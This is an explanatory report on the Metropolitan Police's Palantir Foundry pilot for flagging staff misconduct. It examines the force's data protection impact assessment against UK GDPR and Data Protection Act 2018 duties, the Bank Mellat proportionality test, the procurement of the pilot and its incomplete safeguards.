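# The Metropolitan Police's Palantir pilot and its data protection impact assessment

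## What a data protection impact assessment is and what the law asks of one

A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) is the written analysis that UK law requires before an organisation uses personal data in a way likely to put people at high risk. London's Metropolitan Police wrote a 34-page DPIA for the Culture, Standards and Integrity Ecosystem (CSIE), a pilot in which it ran software from the American company Palantir over its personnel data to look for misconduct. *Met Palantir pilot*, published by the trade publication Computer Weekly on 26 June 2026, reports that the assessment covered more than 50,000 current employees and some former ones, whom the force had decided not to consult. By then the pilot had led to arrests and misconduct inquiries, so the force's reasoning about risk had affected people's careers. The force declined to answer Computer Weekly's follow-up questions, so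 the DPIA is the main evidence of that reasoning.

The Metropolitan Police Service (the Met) polices all of London except the City of London, the financial district, which has its own force. The Mayor's Office for Policing and Crime (MOPAC) oversees the Met and must approve its larger contracts. The Metropolitan Police Federation is the staff association for rank-and-file officers. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, issues guidance and can restrict or ban a use of data. Palantir sells Foundry, a platform for combining and analysing data from separate systems.

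Under data protection law, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, which means information about an identifiable living person, and a processor handles that data on the controller's behalf. In the pilot, the Met is the controller and Palantir is the processor, as long as Palantir acts only on the Met's instructions. A supplier that used the data for its own purposes, such as training its own models, would become a controller for that use.

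### Two sets of rules for one force

Most organisations in Britain follow the UK GDPR, the version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation that the country kept after Brexit. A police force also follows it when acting as an employer. When the force processes data for law enforcement, Part 3 of the *Data Protection Act 2018* applies instead. The Act defines law enforcement purposes as preventing, investigating, detecting or prosecuting criminal offences, carrying out criminal penalties, and protecting the public against threats to its security. Police work is broader than that, as the *Code of Practice on police information and records management 2023* points out, so some of it falls under the UK GDPR. Under the ICO's *Scope and key definitions*, the controller's primary purpose determines which regime applies.

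The ICO illustrates the point with an internal disciplinary case. Someone makes a non-criminal complaint about an officer's conduct. The professional standards department investigates using HR and other internal records, and the UK GDPR governs that work. The investigators then find signs of a crime and pass the relevant data to a specialist team, whose processing falls under Part 3. HR may continue its own inquiry under the UK GDPR, so both regimes can apply to the same records at the same time.

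The pilot's stated concerns were culture, complaints and misconduct, which point to the UK GDPR, but it also turned up alleged criminal offences, and Part 3 would govern the investigation of those. The difference matters to an officer under inquiry because the two regimes give people different rights and set different conditions for using their data. The Met has placed another system under Part 3: retrospective facial recognition, which compares images from past events with police image libraries. The Metropolitan Police's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)*, published for that system, records that the force considered how this decision would affect the people concerned, notably their right to object to processing.

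### From screening to sign-off

Articles 35 and 36 of the UK GDPR, headed *Data protection impact assessment and prior consultation*, apply when planned processing is likely to result in a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The controller must do the assessment before the processing begins. Some kinds of processing qualify automatically, including large-scale use of health data or criminal records, and extensive automated profiling used to inform decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. The ICO has a further list, which includes profiling individuals on a large scale and combining datasets from different sources, according to *UK ICO issues guidance on data protection impact assessments* (2018), a summary by the American law firm Fox Rothschild. A platform that joins dozens of police systems to analyse a whole workforce meets several of these tests, and the Met accepted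 that its processing was high risk.

For processing not on the lists, a controller has to decide whether the risk is high by judging the likelihood and severity of harm together. The ICO's *How do we do a DPIA?* says that a significant possibility of very serious harm can be enough, even if the harm is far from certain, and so can a high probability of widespread but minor harm. Harm includes discrimination, damage to reputation and loss of control over one's own data.

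Article 35 then sets the minimum contents:

- a systematic description of the processing and its purposes;
- an assessment of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate to those purposes;
- an assessment of the risks to the people concerned;
- the measures planned to address those risks, including safeguards and security.

Section 64 of the *Data Protection Act 2018*, the equivalent duty under Part 3, requires a police force to document less when it treats a project as law enforcement. The assessment must cover the processing, its risks, the measures to address them and the safeguards. Section 64 does not separately require the force to assess necessity and proportionality, or expressly require it to seek the views of the people affected.

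In more detailed guidance, the ICO says the description should cover who has access to the data, how long the controller will keep it, how many people it concerns and how far those people would expect this use of it. For each risk, the controller should record the source, a possible remedy and whether the risk has been eliminated, reduced or accepted. Any risk that remains is called the "residual risk". In its facial recognition assessment, for example, the Met used a table to rate each risk for likelihood and impact, set out the mitigations, give a residual rating and name the senior official who signed it off. For the risk that the processing might lack a proper legal framework, the Met rated the likelihood low and the impact high, and judged the residual risk low.

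A controller that has a data protection officer (DPO), the official who advises it independently on data protection law, must seek that officer's advice while carrying out the assessment. The ICO expects the controller to record the advice and, if it doesn't follow it, its reasons. The DPO should also advise at sign-off on whether the processing complies with the law and can go ahead, and should keep monitoring afterwards. The advice needs to come early enough to change something. In its facial recognition assessment, the Metropolitan Police repeats the ICO's view that this work should be done at the start of a project, before any data is used. The DPO's advice on the Palantir pilot is dated 31 March 2026, more than three months after the data went live.

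Article 35 says a controller must seek the views of the people affected or their representatives "where appropriate", without prejudice to commercial or public interests or to security. The ICO's guidance goes further and expects controllers to seek and document those views unless there is a good reason not to. If the data belongs to existing employees, the controller should design a consultation for them or their representatives. A controller that decides not to consult should record the decision "with a clear explanation", for example that consultation would undermine security or be impracticable.

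A police force investigating corruption has an obvious argument of this kind, since officers who know which patterns the software looks for can avoid them. It is a weaker reason not to talk to a staff association about the project's scope and the categories of data in it. Either way, the ICO expects the force to record its reasoning, and the Met's entire entry on the point was "Considered and not required."

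After sign-off, the controller must still review the processing against the assessment where necessary, at least when the risk changes. The ICO advises that the controller may need to repeat the assessment if the nature, scope, context or purposes of the processing change substantially. A pilot that runs past its planned end or takes in more data than it started with is an obvious candidate for review.

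Prior consultation with the ICO is the last safeguard. Rating a project "high risk" at the screening stage triggers the assessment, but the duty to consult under Article 36 depends on the risk left after mitigation. In the ICO's reading, a controller that still faces a high risk, or has chosen to accept one, must consult the regulator before going ahead. If the Commissioner thinks the processing would break the law, the Commissioner has up to eight weeks to give written advice and can extend that by six, with the clock stopping while the ICO waits for information. The official business guide *UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR)* lists the possible outcomes, which range from advice and a formal warning to a limit or ban on the processing. Fourteen weeks is longer than the Met's whole pilot as first planned, at eight to twelve weeks, so whether managers rate the residual risk as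 high can make a large difference to a project's timetable.

The ICO considers it good practice to publish an assessment, with redactions where needed to protect security or commercial confidentiality. The Met published its facial recognition assessment, but the one for the Palantir pilot became public through Computer Weekly.

An impact assessment is a record of reasoning, so a poor one can be evidence of weak governance without showing that the processing was unlawful. An unexplained answer or an unfinished control suggests that managers either went ahead without working through a risk or kept no record of having done so. If Article 35 requires the missing element, the omission may breach that article. Whether the processing itself was lawful depends on the legal basis for using the data, the conditions for sensitive categories and the actual balance of benefit and intrusion. A force could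 satisfy all of those after writing a poor assessment, or fail them after writing an excellent one. The ICO's *Principle (b): Purpose limitation* warns that documentation does not make fundamentally unfair processing fair and lawful. However, the accountability rule requires a controller to be able to demonstrate its compliance, and a controller with a thin assessment has less to show a regulator or a court.

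### Using old data for a new purpose

The substantive rules most relevant to the pilot are in the UK GDPR's chapter of *Principles*. Purpose limitation requires a controller to collect data for specified purposes and not to use it in ways incompatible with them. Data minimisation requires the data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purpose. A system that gathers existing personnel records in one place in the hope of finding patterns is in tension with both principles, because people supplied the records for payroll, sick leave or rostering, and nobody knows in advance which records will prove relevant.

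The law prohibits the use of special category data unless a listed condition applies. This data covers health, racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, sex life and sexual orientation, along with genetic data and biometric data used to identify someone. The conditions likely to apply to an employer include obligations under employment law, assessment of an employee's capacity to work, and substantial public interest with a basis in law. Sickness records are health data, so a police force that wants to search them for signs of misconduct needs a listed condition as well as an ordinary lawful basis.

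Some of these rules changed during the pilot. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 became law in June 2025, but its main provisions on purpose limitation and automated decisions took effect on 5 February 2026, under *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6) Regulations 2026*. The Met's contract with Palantir began on 14 October 2025, and the force's data started flowing into the platform on 18 December. The old rules therefore applied to the original assessment and the first weeks of live data, and the new rules applied to the rest of the pilot.

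The practical difference for purpose limitation is modest. Article 8A of the UK GDPR, inserted by section 71 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, sets out how to decide whether a new purpose is compatible with the original one. The controller considers any link between the purposes, the context of collection and its relationship with the people concerned, the sensitivity of the data, the possible consequences for those people, and the safeguards in place. The ICO notes in its summary of the Act, *Data protection* (2025), that these factors are the same as before. If an employer uses sickness records to look into misconduct, the sensitivity of the data and the prospect of discipline weigh against compatibility. Good access controls weigh in favour, which is one reason it matters whether they exist yet.

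The Act also lists purposes that count as compatible without that weighing, including detecting, investigating or preventing crime. The government's explanatory notes to the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* describe the list as taking over exemptions that already existed in the 2018 Act. The crime purpose helps a force that searches its records for fraud or sexual offences by officers, but it does not obviously cover searches for poor attendance or a bad team culture, which are not crimes. For those searches, the force would have to rely on something else, such as a legal obligation or the compatibility test itself.

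Even if a new use of data is compatible with the original purpose, the controller still has two other duties. It needs a lawful basis for the new use, and a public authority performing its tasks cannot rely on "legitimate interests", the flexible basis that private employers often use. It must also update its privacy information and, in the ICO's words, "tell people before reusing their personal information". This duty is separate from consultation, so an employer with a good reason not to ask its staff for their views may still have to inform them.

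The change to the rules on automated decisions was larger. Before February 2026 an organisation could make a significant decision about someone by purely automated means only where a contract required it, the law permitted it or the person consented. The ICO explains that the Act allows such decisions on most other lawful bases, provided the organisation informs the person and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The old restrictions remain for special category data, and Part 3 has similar changes for law enforcement. None of these rules apply where a human is meaningfully involved in the decision. If software flags an officer and an investigator examines the evidence before deciding what to do, the decision is outside the rules. An investigator who simply approves whatever the software produces is not meaningfully involved. When an organisation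 judges whether human involvement is meaningful, the Act requires it to consider how far the decision rests on profiling.

### The Bank Mellat test

To assess "necessity and proportionality", the Met used a four-part test from a sanctions case, *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013). The UK Supreme Court's judgment recounts that in 2009 the Treasury restricted a major Iranian commercial bank's access to the UK's financial markets because of the bank's alleged connection with Iran's nuclear programme. A majority of the court struck the restriction down as disproportionate. The test that lawyers now take from the case comes from Lord Reed, who dissented. UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality* (2013) follows his reasoning. His dissent has not weakened the test. A later judgment, *Dalston Projects Ltd v Secretary of State for Transport*, records that Lord Sumption, who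 gave the main judgment for the majority, disagreed with nothing in Lord Reed's formulation.

A court applying the test to a measure that limits a fundamental right asks:

1. whether the objective is important enough to justify limiting the right;
2. whether the measure has a rational connection to the objective;
3. whether a less intrusive measure could have been used without unacceptably compromising the objective;
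4. whether the measure's contribution to the objective outweighs its effects on the rights of the people it touches.

Suppose a public employer suspects staff of claiming overtime they did not work, and proposes to combine everyone's rosters, building-entry logs and sickness records. Stopping fraud on public money is important enough that it could justify some intrusion. Entry logs are relevant because they show who was in the building, but the employer would have to explain what sickness records add. It might be less intrusive to check only the logs of staff who made unusually large claims. If that would miss most of the fraud, the employer would still have to weigh the money it expects to recover against the effect on thousands of honest staff whose movements and illnesses investigators could see.

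The employer's own answers are not final. According to Blackstone Chambers' summary of a more recent Supreme Court ruling, a court assesses proportionality for itself, though at the fourth stage it may give some respect to the balance the public authority struck.

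## Why the Met chose Palantir and how the system works, autumn 2025

In the DPIA, which Computer Weekly quotes at length, the Met said the pilot's purpose was to respond "to the gravity of recent events and Panorama documentary on MPS Culture" (MPS is the Metropolitan Police Service). Panorama, the BBC's investigative series, broadcast *Undercover in the Police* at the start of October 2025. An undercover reporter had filmed officers at Charing Cross police station in central London calling for immigrants to be shot, revelling in the use of force and dismissing claims of rape. The London Assembly, the elected body that scrutinises the Mayor, noted in *The Met's response to Charing Cross Panorama* (2025) that these officers hid their real opinions, were wary of the force's professional standards department and took care around new colleagues.

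The Met's Commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, wrote to the Home Secretary and the Mayor that night, in a letter reproduced in the BBC's *In full*. By then the force had known of the allegations for three weeks. It had suspended nine officers and one member of staff within 48 hours of hearing from the BBC, and had since moved 16 sergeants and 34 detention officers out of the station's custody suite. Rowley also promised to make better use of data the force already held. He wrote that the Met was "testing new ways to use AI and data insights" with a "leading expert in data integration and analytics", whom he did not name. This was most likely Palantir, whose contract began on 14 October, less than two weeks after the letter, so some of the work probably came before the contract.

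The force had missed warning signs before. Wayne Couzens, who murdered Sarah Everard in 2021, and David Carrick, a serial rapist, were both serving Met officers, and Police Professional's *Watched, not led* links their cases to weak vetting, supervision and sharing of intelligence. Part of Rowley's response, as he told MPs in the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), was Operation Onyx, which reviewed a decade of sexual allegations, from inappropriate comments to assaults, against people who still worked for the Met. Of the 1,600 people whose cases it reviewed, nearly 400 had left by February 2026. The force also began routinely checking officers' details against the Police National Computer and other intelligence databases. Dismissals rose from 150 in 2020 to around 550 in 2024, according to the London Assembly's *Officer misconduct at the Met* (2026).

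Onyx searched one kind of record, but searching many kinds together had proved harder. The Met's Deputy Commissioner, Matt Jukes (2026), wrote in *Unified Operational Analytics Procurement* that the force had "tried and failed on several occasions" to join up its separate stores of workforce data. His letter defends a larger Palantir contract that MOPAC had just refused, so it gives the Met's own case for the company.

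Linking the Met's data probably would not have exposed the Charing Cross officers. When MPs asked Rowley why the Met had not known about them, he said there had been no "particular strand of information about that misconduct". The film captured private remarks made in front of colleagues who were afraid to object, and rosters and sickness records do not contain such remarks. At best, the software might have picked up indirect signs, such as repeated complaints about the same shift.

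### How a record becomes a flag

The Met planned what it called "an enterprise data observatory", with about 90 metrics drawn from 90 data sources. Each metric is a figure that the system calculates for a person or team, such as hours of overtime in a month. Some sources are ordinary personnel records on sickness, overtime and duty rosters. Others come from police work, including stop and search and custody. Centurion, a system widely used by police forces, holds public complaints, allegations about conduct, staff grievances and civil claims. Jukes also mentions "EBACS data" without expanding the abbreviation. It probably refers to the force's electronic building access control system, which would show when staff entered Met premises.

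The Met first had to connect these systems to Foundry. By 3 November 2025 it had connected one, the Enterprise Data Platform (EDP), which it was building in-house to bring its data together. Live data followed in December.

Palantir (2024) explains the next stage in its service description for government buyers. Automated pipelines take records from each source and convert them into a usable form. Foundry then maps them to an "ontology", a model of the organisation made up of familiar things instead of database tables. For a police workforce, those might be officers, shifts, absences and complaints, with links between them. An investigator comparing an officer's overtime with the complaints against them would once have had to search two systems and match the entries by hand, but Foundry can show both under the same officer. The software can also trace each figure back to its original record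 and log who read, changed or deleted it.

Users see the results on dashboards, with unusual values flagged. The Metropolitan Police's examples of warning signs include persistent absence, unusual overtime and repeated misuse of its computer systems. Jukes wrote that the pilot uncovered 7,000 anomalies that "may indicate error or manipulation". A flag can show little more than that something in the data looks odd, and staff in the Met's Professionalism Directorate, which handles standards and misconduct, have to find out why. The force says automation supports its staff's analysis "rather than replacing professional judgement".

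A made-up example shows how much depends on those reviewers. Suppose 500 people in a workforce of 50,000 are guilty of serious misconduct, and the system flags 80 per cent of them and 5 per cent of everyone else. It would then flag 400 guilty people and 2,475 innocent ones, so only about one flag in seven would be right.

The Met has not published the real figures. It told the trade publication Police Professional that there was "evidence to suggest a correlation" between poor standards and high levels of sickness, absence or overtime (*MPS confirms the use of AI to spot potential misconduct*, 2026). The force cited no study in that statement and did not say how strong the correlation was. Even if the correlation is real, most alerts based on it can be false if the misconduct is rare.

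### The public health approach

In the DPIA, the Met called its method a "public health approach to reducing complaints, corruption and misconduct", with primary, secondary and tertiary tiers of prevention. In medicine, where these terms come from, primary prevention keeps people from getting a disease, as vaccination does. Secondary prevention finds the disease early, as cancer screening does, and tertiary prevention limits the harm to people who are already ill.

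For a police force, primary prevention could mean noticing that one station has heavy overtime and many complaints, and sending it more supervisors. Secondary prevention could mean talking to an officer whose absences have started to rise. Tertiary prevention comes after misconduct has happened, when the force investigates, disciplines and tries to stop it happening again.

The tiers do not all need the same data. Managers can compare stations using totals without names, but they have to know who an officer is to approach them individually. A force that only wanted primary prevention could therefore intrude much less. This is relevant to the third question in the Bank Mellat test, whether a less intrusive measure would have been enough.

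The medical comparison also has a weakness, because a patient who screens positive gets treatment, while an officer whose sickness record attracts attention may get help or a misconduct inquiry. The Met says it will use the same early warnings to offer "timely support" and to take "appropriate action". Officers who fear an inquiry therefore have a reason to come to work ill and say nothing.

### Low attendance and a second job

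The Met's example of a useful pattern is "minimal workplace attendance alongside declared secondary employment". To find it, the system would need records of an officer's scheduled hours, attendance and declared second jobs. Rosters could supply the scheduled hours, and building-access logs could supply attendance.

Each of these facts is unremarkable on its own. Officers may be away from Met buildings because they are in court, on an operation, ill or approved to work from home, and some will have followed a colleague through a door without swiping a card. The force already knows about the second job. Together, the facts raise the possibility that the officer is doing the other job during paid police hours or while on sick leave, but they cannot settle the question because none of them shows where the officer was.

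An investigator would then have to check the officer's leave and duties, speak to a supervisor and read the conditions the force set when it allowed the second job. The officer's role also matters because Met policy expects operational officers to spend between 80 and 100 per cent of their time in the office. The inquiry might end with an innocent explanation, a misconduct case, or an offer of help if the officer took the extra work because of debt.

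The pattern depends on the officer having declared the second job, so it draws attention to officers who followed the rule on declarations and misses those who kept a second job secret, unless another source reveals it.

### What is known about the AI

Much of the system could work without AI, for example by using a rule to compare building entries with a roster. In its contract notice, the Met said it would test whether Foundry could "identify patterns, automate some analysis and reporting and support officer-led decisions". Those functions could involve anything from simple thresholds to machine learning.

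Jukes also describes a more advanced use. During "lawful business monitoring", meaning checks on the use of the Met's own devices and systems, the force used AI to examine a work phone. Together with EBACS data, he wrote, the results showed that a colleague was involved in some inappropriate images. In 2026 the force dismissed the head of its volunteer Special Constabulary for copying intimate images with a work phone, and Hits Radio's *Chief of Met volunteer force fired over intimate images after Palantir probe* reports that investigators had used both Foundry and business monitoring. Neither account makes clear whether Foundry analysed the phone or combined another tool's findings with other records, but either way investigators were using the contents of phones as well as personnel files.

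Palantir sells Foundry together with its Artificial Intelligence Platform, which lets customers apply large language models to their data. In the 2024 service description, the company gives OpenAI's GPT-4 as an example of a model customers could use. The Met's contract notice mentions only Foundry, but Jukes lists "summarisation" among the things the force hoped to carry over from the pilot to other areas of its work. Language models are commonly used to summarise text, so the Met may have used one, but this does not prove it.

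Individual risk scores are also unconfirmed. Police Professional reported in February 2026 that the software gives each officer a score and flags anyone above a set threshold to professional standards. It said the inputs include changes in an officer's finances and large numbers of public complaints, whether or not the force upheld them. The Met's statement to the same publication mentioned neither the score nor these inputs. However, the force recorded in the DPIA that the project would involve profiling and automated decision-making, which is hard to reconcile with its public emphasis on human judgement.

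The Met has not explained publicly how the system weighs its 90 metrics, what triggers a flag or how often flags are wrong. Jukes told the Assembly's police committee that the force had tested the technology for accuracy and for fairness across demographic groups, according to an AI-generated summary in Open Council Network's *Police and Crime Committee* (2026), but the summary gives no results.

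In 2023 all 43 police forces in England and Wales signed up to the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for public bodies to publish descriptions of the algorithmic tools they use. Anna Cardoso of the human rights group Liberty told the Assembly committee that adoption was still very low in December 2026 (Jaffer, 2026, *Low public trust in Met police AI as Palantir returns*).

### A contract for £489,999

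The Met bought the pilot through G-Cloud 14, a government framework in which suppliers list their cloud services in advance and public bodies can buy from the list without running their own open competition. The contract was worth £489,999, according to *Unified Data Platform Phase 1*, the copy of the contract notice on Stotles, a procurement database. The Met must seek MOPAC's approval for any spending above £500,000, so it could sign this contract on its own authority.

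UK Spending's *Unified Data Platform Phase 1* (2026) dates the notice's publication to 23 February 2026, four months after the contract began and two months after live data started to flow. The notice also describes a wider project than a search for misconduct. One of the three objectives was to combine back-office data for "enterprise reporting", and the words "Phase 1" in the title suggest that the Met expected further phases.

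It is hard to judge whether the price was a bargain. The government catalogue entry, Digital Marketplace's *Palantir Platform*, shows a list price of £3 million a licence and a free trial, but does not specify how long a licence lasts.

The contract was due to end on 13 January 2026, but the Met extended it in stages to the end of April. None of the published figures includes a charge for the extra months, although a later contract suggests that one might have been expected. A July 2026 notice, also listed on the procurement database Mercell, gave a price of £1,959,996 for *Culture, Standards & Integrity Ecosystem (CSIE) Capability*, a 12-month continuation of the pilot. This is exactly four times the pilot's £489,999, so £489,999 looks like the rate for three months. Another three months at that rate would have brought the pilot to £979,998, nearly double the level at which MOPAC has to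 approve spending.

The most likely explanation is that Palantir charged nothing for the extension. According to the Open Council Network summary, Jukes put the cost at just under £490,000 for "an extended three-month period". In his letter, he described the extension as "within the scheme of delegation", the rules on what the Met can approve itself. The Met may instead have paid again and treated the extension as a separate purchase below the limit, which the published records do not rule out.

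### Why Palantir

The Met wrote in the DPIA that alternatives to Foundry were "considered but not viable". Computer Weekly found no other supplier named there, no criteria and no comparison between products. The only alternative the Met discussed was its own EDP, which was still connecting systems and taking in data under the second phase of a wider programme. The Met wrote that Palantir was faster, could produce an early working version in time and offered AI that the EDP did not have.

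These are reasonable grounds for buying something instead of waiting for the EDP, but they don't explain why it had to be Palantir. Part of the reasoning is also circular. The force wrote that Palantir had "more enhanced capability" than the EDP "and this pilot is validating that", so it justified its choice with a claim the pilot was supposed to test. Progress was also slower than promised. In mid-March 2026, two months after the pilot was originally due to end, the Met still had no working version ready to test.

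Jukes gave a fuller defence in June 2026. He wrote that earlier attempts to join the data had failed, and that the EDP was progressing slowly and could deliver only part of what the force needed. Palantir came "strongly recommended" by Bedfordshire Police, City of London Police and NHS England. At least two of these were already customers. Bedfordshire's agreements date back to 2023, and the Good Law Project, a legal campaign group, found from Bedfordshire Police's spending records that the force had paid at least £2.9 million. Existing customers can say whether a product works, but their recommendations do not replace a comparison with other products. Jukes does not say whether any of them had used Foundry to look for misconduct among their own staff.

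The Met was already preparing a way to buy analytics from a wider market. Its notice on Find a Tender, the government's procurement site, included a request for "graph based data analytics alongside the MPS Enterprise Data Platform". This kind of analysis looks for links between people, places and events. The force published the notice on 5 September 2025 and edited it on 10 October, four days before the Palantir contract began. The notice gave the arrangement an estimated value of £25 million over five years and an expected start date of 28 November, about six weeks after the mid-October start the force wanted. It does not show that any supplier on the new market could have handled workforce data.

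Cressida Dick, the last permanent commissioner before Rowley, became a paid adviser to Palantir in September 2025, the month before the contract began, according to Novara Media's *Ex-Met Police Boss Works As Paid Advisor for Palantir* (2026). She denies lobbying for the company, and the timing alone is not evidence that she influenced the purchase.

A trial can give the supplier an advantage in any later procurement. The Met recognised this in the DPIA, noting a "risk of lock-in with multiple data sources routing outside of EDP". When the trial ended, the Met's own platform might still lack the sources it had connected directly to Foundry. Still, a three-month trial costing less than £500,000 arguably did not need a full competition. Jukes hoped that a fresh procurement of the larger system could be done in three months, so a competition for the pilot might have taken as long as the pilot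 itself.

Palantir says it designed its software to prevent lock-in. Customers can export their data in open formats such as CSV, and the company promises to delete its copies after the contract ends. A force that left could take its records, but it would still have to rebuild the connections between systems, the metrics and the dashboards, and retrain the staff who used them. By June 2026 Jukes was asking MOPAC to approve another 12 months so that the Met would not lose what it had gained from the pilot, and he expected the force's own data infrastructure to take several years to mature.

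## What the Met's assessment recorded in November 2025

The Met completed the first version of its DPIA on 3 November 2025. The contract with Palantir had been running for 20 days, and live data was due to start flowing 45 days later. Article 35 of the UK GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), requires the assessment to come before the processing, and these dates meet that requirement.

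The force had begun testing before the assessment. Rowley mentioned tests with an outside expert in a letter in early October, and on 3 November the senior responsible officer, the official accountable for the project, wrote of "the testing to date". If those tests used real personnel records, the force processed some personal data before the assessment. The Met has not said what data it used.

The late start also limited what the assessment could change. The ICO lists "using a different technology" as one way to reduce a risk, but the Met had already committed to one company's product.

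### A document with few dates

The Met has not published the DPIA, and no full text appears to be publicly available. This account therefore relies on the passages that Computer Weekly quoted or described, and answers that seem brief when quoted may have had more detail or context in the full document.

The copy that Computer Weekly received on 3 June 2026 was also a later version. The Met called it "an evolving document" in its covering email, and the latest date in it is 31 March 2026. The senior responsible officer's comments are dated 3 November 2025. Computer Weekly gives no dates for the screening answers, the status of the security controls or the answer on consultation, so the Met could have written or revised them at any time between those two dates.

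Few outsiders have been able to check the assessment. MOPAC received a redacted copy on 28 April 2026, according to Jukes. In June, the Home Office was asked in a parliamentary question whether the data protection officer had reviewed and re-approved the assessment as the pilot grew. The Home Office minister Sarah Jones replied in *Metropolitan Police* (2026) that the department does not review forces' assessments and did not hold the information.

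Merseyside Police has also kept a Palantir assessment private. It refused to release a draft for a proposal it never took forward, citing the law enforcement exemption in freedom of information law. The ICO (2025) decided that the request's wording did not cover the draft, so it did not decide whether the exemption would have protected it.

### The high-risk answers

In the screening questions, the Met recorded that the project would involve large-scale processing of special category data, criminal offence data, and data about children under 13 and other vulnerable people. The force also declared that the project would involve profiling, automated decision-making, the use of AI, and surveillance and tracking in public areas, according to Computer Weekly.

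These answers relate to every kind of processing for which Article 35 always requires an assessment, including large-scale monitoring of public places. The answer about public areas is the hardest to explain, because the published descriptions of the pilot mention no cameras. The form may have combined tracking, monitoring and surveillance in one question, or one of the 90 data sources may record where officers go on duty.

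The Met particularly emphasised health data when it explained the high-risk rating. It planned to analyse sickness records for "trends related to adverse sickness leave patterns". Comparing years of absences can suggest, rightly or wrongly, that someone has a chronic illness, is pregnant or has a drinking problem, which a manager would not learn from recording a single absence. Officers with disabilities are especially exposed, because a recurring condition can cause the frequent short absences that such an analysis would pick out.

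According to the ICO's *Data protection and monitoring workers*, an employer must choose its legal condition for using health data before monitoring starts, and needs another condition for using criminal offence data if it is monitoring to detect crime. Computer Weekly does not report which conditions the Met chose.

An example in the same guidance partly supports the force. An employer finds that a few remote workers started later than their timesheets showed, and responds by letting managers see webcam images of staff. The ICO considers this likely to break the law because the employer could have checked log-on times and asked staff to explain any discrepancies. The Met's comparison of rosters with other existing records is closer to checking log-on times than to using webcams. But the employer had a particular problem and one relevant record to check, while the Met was combining dozens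 of sources on everyone.

Combining this data also creates a risk. The Met noted in the DPIA that Foundry would focus heavily on the personal data "and actions" of its employees, and that a theft of the data "could cause harm" and identify individuals. Before the pilot, a thief might have had to break into several systems to get an officer's absences, complaints and duty patterns, which Foundry puts in one place.

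### How the public's data could get in

The answer about children under 13 suggests that the force expected Foundry to hold data on people other than its own staff. According to Computer Weekly, the project covered stop and search and custody information. A stop and search record describes the officer's work, but also the person searched, including their ethnicity and the grounds for suspicion. A custody record can include a detainee's injuries, medication and mental health. The age of criminal responsibility in England and Wales is 10, so some of these records concern young children.

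A complaint against an officer can also identify the person who made it and describe what happened to them. These complaints are held in Centurion, the professional standards system. The Metropolitan Police's privacy notice lists complainants, relatives of people of interest to the police and children at risk among those whose data the force handles. Children may also appear in personnel files, for example when an officer has taken leave to look after a sick son or daughter.

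How much of this the pilot needs depends on what investigators are looking for. To find officers whose searches rarely turn anything up, they need only the number of searches and the results. An officer who keeps contacting the same vulnerable woman is harder to find without some way of recognising her across several records. The Met later reported that the pilot had helped it identify abuse of authority for sexual purposes, in which officers exploit people they meet through their work.

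The ICO suggests pseudonymising data where possible, which means replacing names with codes. This is a middle course between using full records and using totals. The system could detect that one officer had contacted the same coded person ten times, and an investigator with good reason could look up who it was. Computer Weekly does not report whether the Met considered this.

### What "automated decision-making" might mean

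The "yes" on automated decision-making could still be consistent with the Met's assurance in April 2026 that automation does not replace professional judgement. A cautious official might have answered "yes" because software that selects which of 50,000 people an investigator looks at makes a kind of decision, even if humans make every later one. The form may also have asked about automated decisions and profiling together, or the Met may have changed its plans between November and April.

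The legal meaning is narrower because it excludes any decision in which a human is meaningfully involved. If the Met used the term in that sense, and the decisions relied on sickness records, it would have needed either the officers' explicit consent or grounds of substantial public interest, with safeguards. Consent would rarely work because, as the ICO points out, workers can feel they have no choice but to agree to what their employer asks.

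A good assessment would clear this up by setting out the steps between a flag and a decision. ICO advice from 2019, republished by WiredGov as *Data Protection Impact Assessments and AI*, recommends that organisations describe the stages at which automated decisions may affect people, and explain how they will make human review meaningful and how a reviewer can overturn the result.

The Met's *Data Protection Impact Assessment for VAWG 100 project* (2023) covers another project, a monthly ranking of about 35,000 people named as suspects in violence against women and girls (VAWG). According to the assessment, each person's score comes from the sentencing guidelines for the offences alleged against them, and the calculation uses no AI. Two teams check the new names for errors. Officers then prepare a profile of each suspect, and staff can argue at a later meeting that someone should not be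 on the list. The assessment also gives a reason for using each item of personal data.

The comparison is a little unfair to the Palantir pilot, because the published VAWG assessment is a sixth version and covers much simpler scoring. Even so, that assessment explains how the Met calculates the score of a member of the public it suspects of rape, but a police officer whom Foundry flags for unusual overtime cannot find an equivalent explanation.

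### The unfinished safeguards

Computer Weekly found five safeguards that the Met had not finished, and in one case had not planned.

| Safeguard | Status in the DPIA | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Automated access controls | "Partially implemented" | Users opening records they have no need to see |
| Access logging | "Planned but not yet in place" | Misuse that nobody can detect or prove afterwards |
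| Performance tests | Not planned | Slow running, crashes or incomplete results as data and users increase |
| Ability to review, retain and dispose of data | Work on this had "not been conducted" | Old or disproved information staying in the system |
| Documentation of how data moves and changes | None | Errors and extra copies that nobody can trace |

The first two gaps make each other worse. If access controls are incomplete, some users may be able to open a colleague's sickness record or complaint history without needing it for their work. Without a log, the Met might never find out, and it could not easily rule out a leak if an officer alleged one. Because the system is used to look for corruption, a user with too much access could also check whether investigators were interested in a friend.

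The law also requires logging for some of this work. Under section 62 of the Data Protection Act 2018, police forces must keep logs when they process data for law enforcement in automated systems, including records of who consulted or disclosed the data. Foundry can keep such logs, according to Palantir's service description, so the gap probably came from how the Met had set up the software or arranged to use the logs.

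In software projects, "performance tests" usually means checks on speed and reliability under load. Failures of that kind can still hurt someone. For example, if the rosters load but the records of court appearances do not, an officer who spent a week giving evidence may look absent. The term could also refer to the accuracy of the flags, which would make the gap more serious. Jukes has since said that the force tested the technology for accuracy and fairness, but has not said when.

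Documentation matters most when someone disputes a result. An officer accused of claiming false overtime may say that the system counted one shift twice. To check this, an investigator has to know which database the figure came from and how the software processed it. Foundry has tools for tracing this, but they do not show why the Met chose a particular calculation or which other systems received the data.

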